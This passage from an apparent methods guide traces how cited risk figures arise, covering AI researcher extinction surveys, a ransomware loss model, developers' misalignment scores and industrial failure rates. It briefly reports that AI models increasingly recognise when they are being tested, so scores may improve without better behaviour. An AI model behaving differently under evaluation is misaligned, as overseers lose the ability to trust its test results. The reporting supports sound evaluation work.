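Dropping "disempowerment" matters more than misstating the number of respondents. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, warns that shortening the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and nobody knows how much of the probability they gave was for literal extinction.

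Readers could easily have seen the figure several times. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey, including five in the *New York Times* and others in *Bloomberg*, *Vox*, *The Economist* and *Politico*. These count as one source because they all cite the same survey.

Sundin's fact-check made its own error by dividing the 162 answers to the control question by the 4,271 people invited, which gave a response rate of 4%. This counts everyone who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. The headline also claims too much, because doubts about the survey do not show that fewer than half of researchers hold the view.

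### The researchers who did not answer

In each survey, more than four out of five of the invited researchers did not take part. In 2023, about 1,030 of the nearly 20,000 people contacted, or around 5%, are known to have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Any statement about "AI researchers" based on these surveys therefore assumes that nonrespondents would have answered much as respondents did.

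Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because it was an email from strangers asking for more work. Mitchell suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction.

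In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies with several checks on the 2023 survey:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive many away.
- Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
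- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher risk estimates, so their absence pulled the result down.

These checks make it unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% median by answering in large numbers. They do less to rule out the opposite problem, that dismissive researchers chose not to respond. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, but 12 replies are too few to establish whether dismissive researchers were underrepresented.

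The result has only a small margin against this kind of bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%

A nine-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents would therefore be enough. The broader finding, that many researchers take the possibility seriously, could still hold if the difference were much larger.

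Critics also point out that AI Impacts receives funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that prioritises existential risk. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, and that much of the money went on paying respondents $50 each to reduce non-response bias.

The paper's other main defence is that the results are stable. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This shows that the answer does not depend on one unusual group of respondents, but repeating a method can also repeat its bias. In 2019, a different team, Zhang and colleagues, asked researchers from the same two conferences a similar question and got a median of 2%.

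### From opinion to risk

Even a survey that every researcher answered would measure only what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues describe AI experts' predictions as one piece of the puzzle and not a reliable guide to the truth.

Survey estimates about AI can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Other researchers found an even larger effect when they asked college graduates about extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities almost a million times lower than the others.

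Grace doubts that this second effect applies to the AI researchers. Someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a good argument against the 5% being a mistake in filling out the survey, but it does not show that 5% is accurate.

A larger sample would not make the estimates more accurate either. The extra respondents in 2023 made the estimate of average opinion more precise, but respondents disagreed as much as before. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted by OODA Loop, says that surveys of this kind "don't have a good track record", and cites a 2012 study in which AI experts' long-run predictions were no more accurate than those of non-experts.

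A survey figure is evidence of what respondents believe about a risk. Treating it as an estimate of the risk itself requires further support, such as a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions or a model of how the catastrophe would happen that others can test. Without that support, safety assessments should attribute the figure to the respondents, for example by writing "respondents gave a probability of X" instead of "there is a probability of X".

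By this standard, the aeroplane comparison is too strong. An aircraft engineer who gives a 10% chance of a crash can point to a design and test results. Sundin objects that in 2023 the AI in question had been neither designed nor built. The survey does support a more modest argument from Grace, who says people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim and is a reason to investigate the danger more carefully.

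An older survey shows how much estimates depend on who answers. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom circulated an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction before 2100 were 19% from any cause and 5% from superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected several biases to have affected the rest. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on the subject.

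Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability of the same event by the same deadline. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median of 6% among specialists in the various dangers and 1% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. A report could accurately quote 19%, 6% or 1%, and each would leave readers with a very different impression.

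The tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but it covers questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind published estimates of existential risk in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They found no single best method. They mainly criticized researchers in the field for often relying on figures from poor applications of a method when better ways to produce similar results were available. The Oxford survey's 19% and Stern's 0.1% a year are both easy to quote without their original caveats.

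### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey are too old to represent current opinion. The organisation ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

Epoch AI, a research group, looked at people who had forecast AI progress during 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, about twice the share in the 2023 survey. This doesn't show that opinion among AI researchers has shifted, because Epoch describes the group as roughly "junior AI professionals", with views common in the AI safety community. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, but one year of accurate benchmark forecasts is weak evidence that their estimates of catastrophe are also accurate.

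The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a fixed panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public at regular intervals, which makes it easier to see whether opinions change. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 round about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This event is less extreme than extinction, and it excludes disempowerment without mass death, which the AI Impacts questions include. Later writers should therefore not treat the two sets of estimates as measuring the same thing.

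One question in the panel's first report asked people which scenario they expected to match events best, but the report presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its announcement.

Most people have encountered newer estimates through statements by individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article compares the warning to a Boeing safety chief expecting a one-in-ten chance of disaster, much like the aeroplane analogy of 2023. Unlike the 2022 survey's 10%, Hubinger's estimate covers a fixed period. A steady 10% risk per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100.

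Other well-known estimates refer to different events. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. It also reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from the Nobel-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and later reports should include that description when they cite his estimate.

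## Checking AI safety cases and developers' risk reports

AI developers mostly judge their models by what the models can do, rather than by estimating a probability as survey respondents do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which a company sets a capability threshold in its safety framework, tests each model against it, and adds safeguards once a model reaches it. These steps don't measure how likely harm is or how much the safeguards reduce it.

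### What developers publish instead of probabilities

The figures in Anthropic's recent documents are mostly scores and shares. Its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include an automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists four scores from 2026: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Readers can use these scores to rank the models, but not to work out how often any of them would cause harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

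Two projects outside the companies do estimate risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) has assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history to support exact probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) goes further and calculates expected losses in dollars. Everyone who wrote the accompanying methodology paper worked at the research organisation SaferAI, as did nine of the cyber report's 20 authors.

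Safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use, could also contain probabilities. Several researchers have proposed assigning a probability to each claim in a safety case and combining them. The methodology paper points out that if a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. For the conclusion to be 99.9% certain, each claim would have to be about 99.99% certain.

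There is no settled practice to compare safety cases and risk reports with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that new safety practices at AI companies often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

### A ransomware estimate and its inputs

The cyber report is the best of these documents to practise on, because its authors published their reasoning for nearly every input in one of their nine scenarios. Their method has six steps:

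1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into parts that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without useful help from AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how each part would change at different scores.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

In the published scenario, criminal groups of about ten people carry out ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which they both steal and encrypt the data. The formula is:

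annual loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

Without AI, this gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues arrived at the ten groups through a chain of assumptions. They started with 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They reached this total by assuming 150 affiliates for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five others, partly because one supplier, LockBit, once had 193. They then assumed that about a third of the affiliates are ten-person groups and that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size. Of the remaining groups, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through a software flaw.

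The second 40% comes from the website Firewall Times and is a share of *attacks*. The model uses it as a share of *groups*, which is correct only if groups of both kinds attack equally often. Other sources in the same list found data theft in 83% to 96% of cases, but their figures include attacks without encryption.

The figure of 700 is the weakest of these inputs. There are an estimated 80 suppliers, but affiliates were counted for only eight. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the total and the annual loss would both roughly double. The published range of 1 to 40 groups doesn't account for this, because the low, middle and high estimates all start from 700.

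The figure of 200 attempts is a judgement. Three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the authors gave most weight to the lowest, which is based on how much work ten people can do. The other two divide a number of successes by a success rate of 10%, but the finished model uses 6.4%, which would have raised the results to about 550 and 625.

The calculation that gave 350 also changes a unit. LockBit's record is about three victims a year per *affiliate*, but the calculation uses three or four per *person*. The model assumes about 3,000 people, so three or four victims per affiliate would be less than one per person. Another source in the list reports about 2,500 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, or 3.3 per person per year, so the rate used in the calculation may be right even though LockBit's record doesn't support it.

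The 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step of an attack. They range from 50% to 90%, and most are judgements based on scattered industry statistics. Because they are multiplied together, small errors in the same direction compound. If each probability were a tenth higher (66% instead of 60%, for example), the chance of success would rise to 15% and the loss to $241 million. If each were a tenth lower, the loss would fall to $40 million.

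The $0.8 million consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The recovery cost comes almost unchanged from a survey by Sophos, a security company. The ransom figure is based on an average payment of $106,000 in the same survey. Multiplying that by 5.2, the ratio of mean to median ransom *demands* in an earlier survey, gives a mean payment of $550,000, and assuming that 30% of victims pay reduces this to $165,000. Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, also reports a mean payment of about $550,000, which supports the estimated mean, though Coveware's figure covers companies of all sizes.

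The next table changes one input at a time. The alternative number of affiliates is invented for illustration, and the other alternative values come from the cyber report.

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 700 | 1,400 | $205 million |
| Share that steal and encrypt | 40% | 30%, from an older Sophos survey | $77 million |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 350, the authors' second calculation | $179 million |
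| Chance of running the attackers' code | 50% | 20%, the authors' lower bound | $41 million |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $1.5 million, from the previous year's survey | $213 million |
| Ratio of mean to median ransom | 5.2 | 2, the ratio for companies of all sizes | $91 million |

Figures such as the recovery cost go out of date quickly. An analyst who did the same work correctly a year earlier, with the same survey, would have published a loss twice as high.

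Murray and colleagues also compared their result with an outside total. In their model, each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all 3,000 criminals earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the real total for 2024 at $813 million. With twice as many affiliates, the model would imply about $1.2 billion, so the comparison is some evidence that 700 is not far too low. But it tests only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled loss, and it would miss errors that cancel out, such as too many groups making too few attempts.

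### What the expert review could catch

An outside cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine models. The methodology paper describes a test of this kind of review, in which the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who misses up to 63% of such errors could also produce that result (the 95% limit). The experiment tested whether a wrong number would look wrong to an expert, but not whether anyone would compare a plausible number with its source.

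The published report contains an error that such a comparison would probably have caught. One passage gives an average ransom payment of $330,000 and an average demand of $109,000 for companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, which would mean that victims paid three times what the criminals demanded. A later passage gives $330,000 as the median demand and $106,000 as the average payment, so the first passage seems to have swapped the two. The calculation uses the later version, so the error did not affect the report's own results. But a reader who used the $330,000 payment from the first passage in the same calculation would get an annual loss of about $148 million.

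### From a test score to a loss in dollars

The cyber report estimates the effect of AI using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The report takes its scores from other documents. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and a separate study had found that a coding agent running OpenAI's older o3 model solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The report's "state of the art" as of October 2025 therefore combines two systems from different companies.

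No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful crimes, so experts had to estimate the link. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited took part. They estimated what the value of each part of the model would be if an AI system could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Like the NRC's pipe-break panel, they gave a range around each best guess and could revise their answers after a joint discussion.

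Some of the links between benchmark scores and risk estimates are weak. The estimated size of a ransom depends on the Cybench score because the benchmark includes encryption puzzles, although according to the paper, ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. One specialist gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

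The nine specialists covered only the ransomware scenario described above. Estimates for the other eight scenarios came from simulated experts, five invented personalities all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied together, the human specialists' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

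The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human specialists did. One model produced all the answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts' personalities may have been too similar.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI *reduces* the risk. The report attributes this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which cut off the long upper tails and so lowered the mean. A later writer who cited these scenarios as evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful would be quoting the report accurately but repeating an artefact.

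The ransomware scenario can be misread in a similar way. The estimated loss without AI is $102 million, which comes from a simple multiplication. With AI, the most common result of the simulation using simulated experts is $103 million. Anyone who compared these two figures would conclude that AI makes no difference, but the second is the peak of a very wide distribution, with a 5th percentile of $9 million and a 95th percentile of $1.7 billion. Comparing the means shows that losses increase with AI.

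### Why the authors published numbers anyway

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and list many limitations. Attackers rarely publish anything about failed attempts. The model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that criminals can get round an AI model's safeguards. Experts who review a finished model may keep their own estimates too close to its numbers. Rare, very expensive attacks probably need a separate estimate.

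Their main argument for publishing is that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, if they had written that "many" criminals carry out such attacks, rather than 700 affiliates, nobody could have noticed that they counted the affiliates of eight suppliers out of 80. Numbers also make it possible to set limits on risk, as aviation regulators do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

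In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be seen to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and no increase follows, the modelers have to review it. This check works less well for a narrow scenario. If ransoms in the published scenario rose tenfold, from about $21 million to $210 million, the worldwide total would rise by less than a quarter. Sophos found that the average ransom payment halved in a single year, so such an increase in the total could easily go unnoticed among other changes.

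The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, such as "$100 million to $1 billion", would make the uncertainty harder to overlook. But the choice of band can still depend on one doubtful input. With the lower ransom ratio in the table, the loss falls from $102 million to $91 million, which puts it in the band below.

### Following three of Anthropic's claims to their evidence

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how developers could decide when to slow down. Kaplan was replying to an OpenAI proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

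| Claim | Evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss is a poor limit on its own | Loss figures from both companies, compared with a capability index | The comparison, but not the loss measurements |
| Larger models behave better in tests | Misalignment scores in four system cards | The published scores, but not whether the models behave the same way in use |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train | Anthropic's own records | Nothing, without access to the company |

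The first claim has the best support. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index, while its o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Results for Anthropic's own models also support the claim, since three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second claim is based on only four models, and Kaplan warned that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. The scores may therefore fall even if the models' behaviour has not improved.

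Outside reviewers can check more than ordinary readers can, but they may not be able to publish what they find. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

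METR's review was much better than the review of the Nimrod safety case, where the independent adviser supported the sign-off without reading the reports. METR saw the evidence and told readers what was missing. But it reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Anyone who cites METR's conclusion is citing a second opinion on Anthropic's data, which should not count as additional data.

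Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. If several groups examined the same records, they could at least show how much the conclusions depend on the evaluator.

### Estimates of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers usually keep it secret, so outsiders estimate it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said the same that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Both statements come from one company's records, so they count as one source.

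The error matters because 10²⁶ operations is also a regulatory threshold, which Anthropic called a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. A mistaken public estimate can mislead the people who choose such a threshold, although which models the rule covers depends on the real figure. If they believed that ten leading models each used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, they would expect a threshold of 10²⁶ to cover all ten, but it would cover none if each had actually used 8 × 10²⁵.

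McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because of it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

Policymakers have relied on training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model is, but neither of IT之家's articles names a policy document that relied on a mistaken estimate for a particular Claude model. To show that a document did, a reader would have to find the estimate cited in it and show that the correct figure would have changed the recommendation.

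*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, comes closest to a concrete example. It discusses "Plan A", a proposal under which developers could share better training methods because inspectors would monitor every computing centre large enough to exploit them. Its objection is that if leading models need less computing power than people thought, smaller, unmonitored centres might be able to exploit the methods too. This is reasonable, but the post does not show that the plan's numbers came from public estimates of Claude.

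The post shows how quickly a claim can change. Anthropic's statement was about "most of the Claude models we released this year". One day later, backslashN reported it as being about the company's "frontier models, for the most part". Another user pointed out that, under the original wording, the largest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Has an error spread from one AI safety case to another?

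The cyber report, its methodology paper and METR's assessment document some of the conditions necessary for an error to pass from one AI safety case into another. None of them describes such an error, but they were not designed to find one, so the lack of examples is not evidence that it has never happened.

Developers already use each other's internal measurements. Kaplan's argument about pretraining loss includes OpenAI's figures, which outsiders cannot reproduce without OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had measured them wrongly, Anthropic's argument would contain the error too, but it would probably do little harm because the three versions of Claude Sonnet support the same conclusion.

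Safety assessments can also rely on test results from outdated models. The cyber report's "state of the art" models were more than a year old by December 2026, and much stronger ones had come out. A safety case that cited the report's estimates for "current AI" would be using results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 without naming either. A company could similarly apply an earlier model's test results to its successor, but none of these documents records a case in which that led to an error.

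Parameters may soon pass from one risk model to the next. Another of the cyber report's nine scenarios is about criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware groups. Its estimate of the final damage relies on rough assumptions about the ransomware attacks that follow, and the report suggests linking this model to the ransomware model in future. The password model would then use the figure of 700 affiliates if it took the number of ransomware groups from that model, and the $550,000 ransom if it took the loss per attack. If the two scenarios then agreed on the cost of ransomware, it would be because they shared an estimate.

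## Recording, correcting and updating cited figures

An analyst who reuses the figure of 700 ransomware affiliates needs to know that it covers only eight of about 80 suppliers. If the next report repeats the figure but omits this limitation, its readers have to trace it to its source again.

### What to write down

A usable record fits in a short table. This one is for the Dutch pressure-tank frequency:

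| Entry | Dutch pressure-tank frequency |
|---|---|
| Figure and unit | 10⁻⁶ per vessel-year, split equally between two kinds of release |
| Origin | COVO study, 1981, using older surveys of boilers and steam vessels |
| Kind of origin | A count that experts then lowered by judgement |
| Definition | Catastrophic failure of the tank, including connections up to the first flange |
| Setting | Well-run sites; aircraft crashes and some other outside causes need a separate addition |
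| Changes and reasons | Reduction from the boiler rate: no reason found. Split in two: for calculation only |
| Uncertainty range | None in the rules; for LPG tanks, an upper limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Last check | History reviewed in 2006; rate tested in 2004, for LPG tanks only |

"No reason found" is a useful entry, because it saves the next analyst from searching the same documents.

The entry for changes can also keep readers from mistaking two versions of a number for two estimates. HSE's report on its joint project with the Netherlands gives the COVO frequency as 9.25 × 10⁻⁷ for chlorine vessels, while other accounts give 10⁻⁶. The 8% difference is harmless, but someone who found both numbers without this history might think they were independent estimates that agree.

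### Scoring a figure with NUSAP

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, devised NUSAP, a standard notation for such records. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, spread covers random error, while assessment is a judgement of reliability, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". Pedigree describes how people produced the number, with scores from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria.

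Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) tried the NUSAP scheme on a study that had combined several models, and data of very uneven quality, into a single value for wetlands. They used it to identify the main uncertainties, which could not be seen from the single value.

For the Dutch tank figure, the first four entries could read:

- Numeral: 1
- Unit: 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per vessel-year
- Spread: not stated; the British figure is twice as high
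- Assessment: perhaps slightly pessimistic for LPG tanks in normal service, unknown for other substances

PBL's example pedigree matrix has four criteria. It was designed for emissions data, and PBL notes that other kinds of information may need other criteria, but these four suit a failure rate reasonably well. The scores below are one possible reading.

| Criterion | What it asks | Score | Reason | Another defensible score |
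|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy representation | Did they measure the right thing? | 2 | Boilers resemble storage tanks but work under different conditions | 1 |
| Empirical basis | How direct are the data? | 2 | The figure derives from counts of real failures | 1, because judgement changed the count so much |
| Methodological rigour | Did they use an accepted method? | 1 | Nobody recorded the reason for the reduction | 0 |
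| Validation | Has anyone compared it with independent data? | 2 | The 2004 study covered only LPG tanks | 3, if the figure is for an LPG tank |

PBL summarises the scores by dividing their sum by the highest possible sum, which here gives 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44. The result would be 0.25 with the harshest scores in the table and 0.50 with the most generous. Before the 2004 study, the validation score would have been 0 and the overall result 0.31, so the study gave the cited figure stronger support without changing its value.

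The total can hide a serious weakness, since a good validation score makes up for a method that nobody can reconstruct. It is better to print all four scores. The pipe-break estimates in NUREG-1829 would also score low on empirical basis, but much higher on method, because the panel's procedure is documented.

PBL suggests comparing the strength of each input with its influence on the result. In the invented planning case, the vessel frequency contributes three-quarters of the calculated risk, so a strength of 0.44 is a concern. The same score for the loading hose, which contributes 6%, would matter less.

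Two of the pitfalls that PBL lists are easy to fall into here. People tend to give high scores to numbers that they or their own institute produced, so somebody else should do the scoring. It is also a mistake to read a low score as a sign of bad work, because the original researchers may have done the best anyone could with the available knowledge.

### Written reasons at the regulators

HSE keeps a similar record for exceptions to its standard failure rates. *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) lists the standard rates, many of which HSE staff derived in the early 1980s for chlorine plants. When an inspector has to assess equipment that the list doesn't fit, a specialist recommends a rate and writes a Failure Rate Advice note. The form has spaces for the request, the advice, its basis, associated documents, a signature and dates. Colleagues who review the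 case also see the note.

Staff then list the note beside the standard rate. The entry for small storage tanks, for example, shows that note 117_2 revised note 117 and supplied hole sizes for tanks of unknown capacity. The notes are confidential, however, so an outside analyst can learn that a special rate exists but not what justified it.

Some of the standard rates have the same problem. HSE's frequencies for double-walled tanks of liquefied natural gas (LNG) are exactly a tenth of those for other refrigerated double-walled tanks, in all four categories of release. HSE explains that an earlier review found no recorded failures of LNG tanks, and cites a confidential report that recommended the reduction. The reduction may be sound, but readers can't check why HSE chose a factor of ten.

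HSE also answers challenges in writing, so later readers can see what it decided even if they disagree. In its *Response to UKOPA Concerning their Issue paper* (2025), HSE defends counting an incident at Palaceknowe, where ground movement damaged a pipeline. UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, had objected and proposed calculating such failures from pipe wall thickness. HSE replied that no data would support that method.

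In the Netherlands, state secretary Atsma conceded to parliament that the origin of failure frequencies is not always fully documented. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* now sets out who must take which steps before a prescribed method changes. The procedure helps record future changes, but it can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down in 1981.

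### The British and Dutch attempt to count again

In 2010 HSE and RIVM commissioned a study of whether they could replace their old rates altogether. For pressure vessels and pipework, the team tried to count the failures and the equipment in service.

Counting failures was the easier half of the work. The team had files on 998 British and 63 Dutch accidents, which it coded in Storybuilder, a program that records causes, failed safeguards and consequences. None of the Dutch accidents involved the failure of a pressure vessel's body. The classifications were often too vague to show what had broken, so analysts had to go back to the original accident descriptions. Anyone citing HSE's report could also confuse two groups of 23 British accidents. One group came from a European database, and the other consists of the accidents among the remaining 975 in which a vessel or pipe failed mechanically.

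The team had less success counting the equipment at the 12 British and 20 Dutch sites it examined. The companies' safety reports were of some use for vessels, although Dutch cross-checks showed that they were unreliable, and they contained little information about pipework. Researchers could count spherical tanks fairly well on Google Earth, but they couldn't count indoor equipment that way. In Britain, companies were very reluctant to share data with regulators.

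The team proposed building the database in stages over about ten years. Even a complete database would have been too small to test the vessel figure. If the two countries had 10,000 such vessels, ten years of perfect records would give 100,000 vessel-years. The expected number of failures at the Dutch rate would be 0.1, and a record with no failures would only put the upper limit on the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per vessel-year, thirty times the Dutch figure. The database could have been much more useful for estimating the rates of pipe failures and small leaks, which happen more often.

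The analysis of accidents continued, but no general update of the failure rates followed. RIVM's *Analysis of incidents involving hazardous substances at installations* covers 2024, and inspectors and companies use the results to improve safety. The Dutch rules of 2020 still used the old tank frequencies, as did many entries in the British list of 2017.

HSE has had more success with one subject at a time. It asked its laboratory to review pipeline rates that were more than ten years old, and it updated the aircraft crash rates in its list. It also once kept a database for offshore oil and gas with the kind of equipment count that the joint project lacked. A failure rate goes out of date when people stop counting the equipment, even if they still report every accident. The industry body OEUK has since had to look for a sustainable way to maintain the database (*Accident and Failure Frequency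 Data Group*).

### Data rules for reactors without a history

Nuclear engineers have stricter rules about data. The American standard for risk assessments of advanced reactors requires analysts to base failure rates on relevant evidence, describe the uncertainty, and update the rates once the plant has its own records. Analysts may use data from other facilities if they justify it.

Advanced reactors use coolants such as liquid sodium, gas or molten salt instead of ordinary water, and no commercial fleet of them has operated in the United States. Much of the operating experience comes from test reactors that shut down decades ago. In *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing*, Vaddi and Yigitoglu (2026) propose 12 characteristics for judging data from such sources. Eleven describe the source, including its purpose, age, operating conditions, number of components and treatment of uncertainty,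 and the twelfth is whether the data can be applied to the new design.

They also separate descriptions of failures from failure rates. If a pump corrodes in a small test loop of molten salt, designers of a full-sized reactor can learn that the pump may corrode, but they can't use the loop's failure rate without showing that the conditions are similar. Laboratory staff often intervene by hand where a commercial plant would be automatic. Old records may also list a pump as "failed" when it only worked less well, while in a risk model a pump has failed only if it stops.

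The standard has no direct counterpart to one characteristic, public access to the source. An analyst could therefore meet its data requirements with a figure that outside readers can't trace.

Vaddi and Yigitoglu describe an earlier method for a gas-cooled reactor in which analysts corrected existing failure rates for similar components but gave completely new components "challenging" target values. This is a reasonable way to start a design, but if a later report copied those targets into a table of failure rates, it would repeat NASA's mistake with the Shuttle boosters, unless the table had a column showing how each figure originated.

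The 2026 paper does not demonstrate its scheme in detail, so there is no evidence yet that two analysts would judge the same source alike. Rae and colleagues note that documentation under the main American nuclear standard should be detailed enough for experts to review the work, but that there is also limited evidence on how well such peer reviews find errors.

### A maturity model for whole assessments

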